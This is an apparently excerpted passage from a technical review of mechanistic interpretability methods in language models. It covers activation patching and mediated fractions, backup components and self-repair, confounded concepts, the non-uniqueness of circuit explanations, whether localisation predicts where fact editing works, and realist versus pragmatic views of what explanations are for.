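Here own_r is the part's contribution at the halfway point, and γ_r is the rate at which that contribution changes with the core's signal. γ_r was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 parts, and negative for 52 of those 68. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed 2.1 logits against the right verdict in the intact model. As Ahmad and colleagues weakened the core's signal and then reversed it, the neuron's contribution shifted to 3.9 logits in favor of that verdict. Straight lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others with an R² of 0.65 to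 0.91, which is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost.

The two accounts can predict the same ablation result. A part with own_r = 2 and γ_r = −2 contributes 0 in the intact model, 2 when the core's signal is removed and 4 when it is reversed. Under ablation it would look like a dormant backup, even though its response is linear throughout. A single deletion can't distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one, so most earlier experiments are compatible with both accounts. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect-object circuit, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the linear law, all seven with negative slopes. In the larger models, they selected parts because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold for other parts.

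Saying that a behaviour depends on a component can mean two things. The behaviour may fail when the component is disabled and the rest of the network is free to respond, which ordinary noising measures. Or it may fail only if the rest of the network can't respond. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested this second kind of dependence by disabling the name movers and holding the backups it had identified at their normal outputs, which sharply lowered the logit difference. Ordinary noising shows whether removing a component will stop a behaviour, but finding out what the component normally contributes requires something closer to the second test.

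### The named concept

Researchers choose the name of a feature, and two prompts often differ in more ways than that name describes. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. An internal representation of toxicity might mediate the refusal, or the model might respond to a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group.

Suppose that every toxic prompt in an experiment mentions a certain group and no harmless prompt does. An attention head that detects only the mention could then mediate 100% of the effect, and the researcher might report that it represents toxicity. New prompts with the same correlation would not expose the mistake. The researcher would need harmless prompts that mention the group and toxic ones that don't.

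Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, an experiment can separate two concepts only if it includes a case where one changes without the other. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even a method mathematically guaranteed to recover what varies will recover a mixture of the two.

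### Other routes to the same output

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if several causes are each enough to produce it. Mueller and colleagues start from David Lewis's definition, which says an event depends on a cause only if it would not have happened without it. By this definition, an overdetermined outcome doesn't depend on any one of its causes. As in the backup-route case, each cause can have a denoising fraction of 100%, so a researcher who finds one may easily mistake it for the only route.

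Lewis later extended the idea to chains of causes and effects. Mueller and colleagues recommend using "mechanism" for such a chain, so one output can have several mechanisms. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the layers that would have produced it if that layer had not. They suggest that formal theories of actual causation, which address what caused a particular outcome, might help.

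A fraction of 100% by both noising and denoising is better evidence, but still doesn't exclude other routes. For example, if switching to the clean prompt makes the mediator add 4 to the output while two other routes add 3 and −3, the clean and denoising runs output 4, and the corrupted and noising runs output 0. Both fractions are 100% because the other two routes cancel. On prompts that activate only one of those two routes, the fractions would be far from 100%.

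### Many algorithms for one network

Knowing exactly where an effect passes doesn't reveal how the network computes it. For example, copying a complete cut gives a mediated fraction of 100% by both measures, whatever algorithm the network uses.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

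The circuit-first search tested every sub-network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. It then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each remaining neuron's activations. The search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if swapping the neurons' activations between inputs always produced the output the formula predicted. They tested two of the 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement in their scheme. Both had perfect matches, 159 in total.

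The swaps are a form of activation patching, and both formulas passed every one. A researcher who had thought of only one formula would have seen a perfect score and no sign that the other fitted equally well.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. The medians below leave out networks in which they found no explanation.

| Search | XOR example | Median with 2 neurons per hidden layer | Median with 5 neurons per hidden layer |
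|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits first | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms first | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

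These counts include circuits that differ from each other by only one connection, and they include the same algorithm once for each place where it fits, so they overstate how many substantially different accounts of a network exist. But the two XOR formulas are different algorithms, so perfect scores don't guarantee that an explanation is unique. Selecting for simplicity also left more than one explanation.

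The networks were tiny MLPs without attention, so the numbers can't carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. Their result for networks trained on several gates suggests one possible reason, since a network that has to perform more tasks with the same neurons has less room for alternative explanations. A large language model performs a great many tasks, but it also has far more components, and the number of explanations grew steeply with network size.

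### Where to edit a fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a location that mediates the recall of a fact is the best place to change that fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

To locate each fact, they added noise to the embeddings of its subject, then restored the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time. This gave a denoising fraction for each layer, based on the probability of the right answer. They then used ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability it achieved.

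At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with higher denoising fractions were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the denoising fraction raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's near-perfect success makes this less surprising. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for any measure to predict. The result is more convincing in Hase and colleagues' wider comparison of four editing methods and five objectives, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and the denoising fraction never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the objective imitated the localisation experiment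 by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer could then override what the model retrieves at another. If so, the denoising fractions may accurately describe the original model without showing which layer is best to edit. Localisation was still useful for choosing which token to edit, because it pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

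GPT-J is small by current standards, and the experiments covered only short English statements of fact. In any model, though, patching changes an activation on one prompt, whereas an edit changes weights that the model uses on every prompt, so success at one is at most indirect evidence about the other.

### When a low fraction misleads

Researchers can also be wrong to dismiss a part with a low fraction. If a mechanism is spread over many parts, each may mediate very little, as the single-layer swaps did in the authority study. Denoising also misses parts that work only together with others.

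*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. No score calculated from these measurements could then distinguish them, and collecting more prompts of the same kind would not help. Their measurements differ only after the researcher disables the component that the backup replaces.

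#### Poor interventions

The replacement value may also fail to remove the signal. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement as a value of λ. If v is the inserted activation, m the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts, and Δ the activation on the other prompt minus the activation on the current one, then

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the midpoint is 2, and a researcher sets the activation to zero. On a true statement, Δ is −2 and λ is −2, which goes beyond full reversal. On a false statement, Δ is 2 and λ is 2, so setting the neuron to zero doubles its signal. A researcher who tested only false statements would conclude that the neuron works against the right verdict. Replacing the activation with an average can fail in a way that is harder to notice, because an average close to the original value leaves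 λ near 1 and changes almost nothing.

Replacing activations with values from other prompts avoids some of these problems but adds noise. McGrath and colleagues found that such replacements removed a block's direct contribution on average, but the effect of each replacement varied considerably.

#### Low power

A small experiment may miss a real effect. If a mediator's true fraction is 10% and its indirect effect varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of half the total effect, 25 pairs give a standard error of 10 percentage points. The researcher would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing the fraction from zero at the 5% level.

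More pairs don't solve the problem if the controls also carry part of the feature, as the best control in Llama may have done in the authority study. A failed comparison therefore means that the experiment hasn't shown specificity, but it doesn't show that the part is irrelevant. To support irrelevance, a researcher would need an intervention known to remove the signal and an interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that matters.

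### The dispute over aims

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation is for. Some want to discover the algorithm the network runs. Others hold that an explanation is a simplified model of the network and is good if it predicts the results of interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates mechanistic interpretability with the first view, which it calls a type of scientific realism, but prefers the second, pragmatic view.

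Non-uniqueness is a serious problem for a realist, because at most one of several incompatible algorithms can be the one the network runs. It matters less to a pragmatist if all the algorithms make correct predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but predict the same observations. They suggest that interpretability may face a similar limit.

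They also think the argument over the subspace illusion is largely about what an explanation should do. A direction that misdescribes how the model normally produces its output fails as a realist explanation, but it may still let a researcher predict and control that output. This settles only part of the argument, since Wu and colleagues also doubted that some of the reported effects were large enough to matter.

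#### The objection to pure pragmatism

Joshi and colleagues object that a pragmatist can't avoid questions about internal structure. If an explanation has predicted every test result so far, that is a reason to rely on it in a new setting only if the tests have ruled out other explanations that would fail there. They cite steering vectors that become unreliable on new kinds of prompts and edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question.

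They therefore ask researchers to specify which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which explanations fit the evidence equally well. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the use. A classifier that reads a feature from the activations still works if the method has mixed that feature with others in a linear, reversible way. Steering requires at least the right subspace, and editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual feature. This compromise is useful because it requires uniqueness only where a mistake would change the result.

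Published claims often lack this precision. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the evidence supports, for instance when a paper refers to "the" circuit on the basis of a patching result. The study was a pilot that assigned a standard causal meaning to words such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may have used in a weaker sense.

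Joshi and colleagues also classify necessity on a specific prompt as a counterfactual claim that patching doesn't establish. This seems too strict for a deterministic network, because the researcher can rerun the same prompt without the part and see whether the output changes. The self-repair experiments do show why the researcher must specify how the rest of the network can change in that run. Claims about concepts are harder to establish, because no single run shows whether an activation represents toxicity or something that accompanied toxicity in the data.

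#### The value of the fraction on each view

A pragmatist reads a mediated fraction as a prediction that patching the same part in the same way on similar prompts will reproduce about the same share of the total effect. Researchers can test this directly on new prompts, and it can be correct even if nobody knows what the part represents. The results of Hase and colleagues show that the prediction is narrow, so a researcher who wants to use the fraction to choose where to edit, steer or monitor a model needs to check that it also predicts success at that task.

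For a realist, the fraction constrains which mechanisms are possible. If natural values produced the effect and the whole-state check confirms it, any correct account must include an effect through that location on those prompts. Many accounts may meet this requirement. Mueller and colleagues equate an algorithm with a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise, and a single fraction describes one node of that graph on one set of prompts.

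The same additional experiments would often serve both aims. In the toxicity example, a realist could test the head on harmless prompts that mention the demographic group to learn whether it represents toxicity or the mention of the group. A pragmatist could use the same test to check whether the explanation still predicts refusals when mentions of the group no longer correlate with toxicity.
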